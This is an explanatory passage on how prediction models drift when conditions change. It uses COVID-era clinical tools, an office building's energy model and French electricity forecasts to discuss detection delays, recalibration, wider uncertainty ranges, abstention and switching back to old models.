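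Some models stayed accurate during the pandemic. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a model that helps doctors decide whether to order a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. The study included 328 COVID-19 patients, although the model had not been trained on any. Its accuracy stayed within the control limits throughout the year from October 2021. By then hospitals had more than a year's experience of the disease, so this was a milder test than the spring of 2020. Still, the result shows that a well-known disruption is not, by itself, a good reason to withdraw a model.

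### When people know about a change but misjudge its effect

People who already know about a change may still be wrong about its effect. *Counterfactual Analysis*, by Oguchi, Ghosal and colleagues, examined two major changes at an office building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Engineers upgraded the building's cooling and ventilation in the winter of 2018–19, and most of the staff began working from home in early 2020. For each change, the researchers fitted a model to data from the July before and compared its predictions with the meter readings from the July after.

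The upgrade saved about 684 kWh a day. Subtracting one July's consumption from the other's would have given 514 kWh, because it ignores the difference in weather. During remote work, the building surprisingly used about 222 kWh a day more than the model predicted, even though the offices were almost empty. The building's sensors recorded higher fan speeds and airflow, which may explain the extra consumption. Ventilation was probably increased to reduce the risk of infection.

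On data from the summer of 2019, the model's typical daily error was about 237 kWh. The upgrade therefore caused a shift of nearly three standard deviations, and remote work caused a shift of just under one. With one false alarm per 1,000 days, the formula gives a delay of about 2 days for the upgrade and 16 days for remote work. Oguchi and colleagues knew both dates and used no detector. But a manager who assumed that an empty building was saving energy could have learned from the prediction errors in about two weeks that it was not.

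Short events are harder to detect in time. The researchers also looked at two periods of wildfire smoke, lasting 9 and 14 days, and could not draw a conclusion about either. In the 9-day period, the estimated saving was 65 kWh a day, about a quarter of the typical error. A detector would need months to find a shift that small.

### Predicting with only a few days of new data

After an alarm, the operator has a model that no longer fits and too few new readings to train another. Obst and colleagues advise against learning a new model from scratch then. The operator can rarely prepare a replacement in advance, either. Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, trained models on 102,666 operations from before the pandemic to predict deaths after surgery. They concluded that nobody could have foreseen how much the pandemic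 would change the data, so the models could be adjusted only in retrospect.

One option is to use a simpler model. Oguchi and colleagues had only about 30 daily readings for each fit, so they chose a straight-line model whose only input was the day's highest temperature, and a method that averages the three most similar days. More often the operator can keep most of the old model and correct a small part of it, as when the Kalman filter was used to adjust the French GAM.

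Which part to correct matters a great deal. Suppose the engineer at the office building has ten days of new readings after an alarm, all from days between 26 and 30°C, and the next day is 20°C. The table shows how three corrections would perform if the cause was the new chiller, and if it was the departure of a tenant who had used 100 kWh a day.

| Correction | Error at 20°C after the new chiller | Error at 20°C after the tenant left |
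|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average recent error | 54 kWh too low | About right |
| Refit the cooling slope only | About right | 80 kWh too high |
| Refit the slope and the base load | Typically 73 kWh either way | Typically 73 kWh either way |

Refitting both numbers makes no assumption about the cause, but ten days of readings in a narrow range of temperatures cannot determine them. Each of the simpler corrections works well for one cause and badly for the other. Calling the building's manager is therefore more useful at this stage than collecting another week of readings at similar temperatures.

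In medicine, the smallest correction is *recalibration*, which adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing the order in which the model ranks patients. *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* tested a model for COVID-19 patients on 2,892 later admissions to the same six hospitals. The model still ranked patients nearly as well as before, but fewer of those it flagged went on to die or need a ventilator, because both outcomes had become rarer. Recalibration might be enough in such a case, and it requires far fewer observed outcomes than building a new model.

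### Wider ranges, abstaining and human judgement

An operator who can't yet correct the prediction can at least widen the range around it. Suppose the office model's cooling slope is 20 kWh per degree, with a standard error of 0.5. At 28°C, the 95% range is about 79 kWh either side of 700, and daily scatter accounts for nearly all of that. If the engineer raises the slope's standard error to 5 after an alarm, the range widens to 125 kWh either side.

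In a Kalman filter, the same step speeds up learning. The next day's reading would move the prediction by only 1.5% of the gap between them with the small standard error, but by 61% with the large one. With the large one, a single reading of 633 kWh lowers the prediction for the next 28°C day from 700 to 659 kWh. But the filter reacts just as strongly to a faulty reading. A wider range also helps only users who can act on it, such as a grid operator who can keep more power stations in reserve.

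A model can also abstain on individual cases. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model that labels unfamiliar patients "indeterminate" instead of giving them a score. This is less drastic than Michigan's pause because the model keeps working for everyone else. But it depends on the patient's data looking unusual, so a new disease that produced familiar fevers and blood counts would pass the check.

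Human judgement was the first fallback in both the French and the Michigan cases. Specialists at EDF corrected the forecasts by hand in the first weeks of the lockdown, and Michigan's doctors and nurses went back to looking for sepsis without the alerts. Neither case shows how accurate the people were. Obst and colleagues compare only automatic forecasts, and Wong and colleagues counted alerts, not missed infections. The Saturday forecast does suggest that a rough human idea can be valuable. It came from someone noticing that daily demand in lockdown followed the pattern of an ordinary Saturday. On its own, it was less accurate than the unadjusted GAM. But it predicted too little when the other models predicted too much, and including it cut the combined forecast's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%.

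### When the old conditions may return

A fallback that suits the new conditions can become less accurate than the original model when those conditions end. Obst and colleagues, for example, measured how the coefficients of an Italian model had changed since late February, scaled the changes to the size of French demand and added them to the French model. Over the first two days of the French lockdown, the adjusted model had an error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the unadjusted GAM. From mid-April, its error was about twice that of the unadjusted GAM, because Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand.

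The combined forecast used the old model alongside the adapted ones, shifting weight each day towards those that had recently been most accurate. The Saturday and Italian forecasts had heavy weight at first, then less as the other methods caught up in accuracy. An operator with a single building can do the same on a small scale by continuing to run the old model after replacing it and storing its predictions. If a temporary tenant leaves and the readings return to their old pattern, the old model's errors will shrink within days, and the operator can switch back without waiting for enough data to refit.

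Finlayson and colleagues recommend running a model silently, without showing its output to doctors, before using it in a new setting. A hospital that has paused a model could do the same, comparing the model's scores with later diagnoses to see when it is fit to use again. If the hospital stops calculating the scores, it has to make that decision without any evidence from the model.
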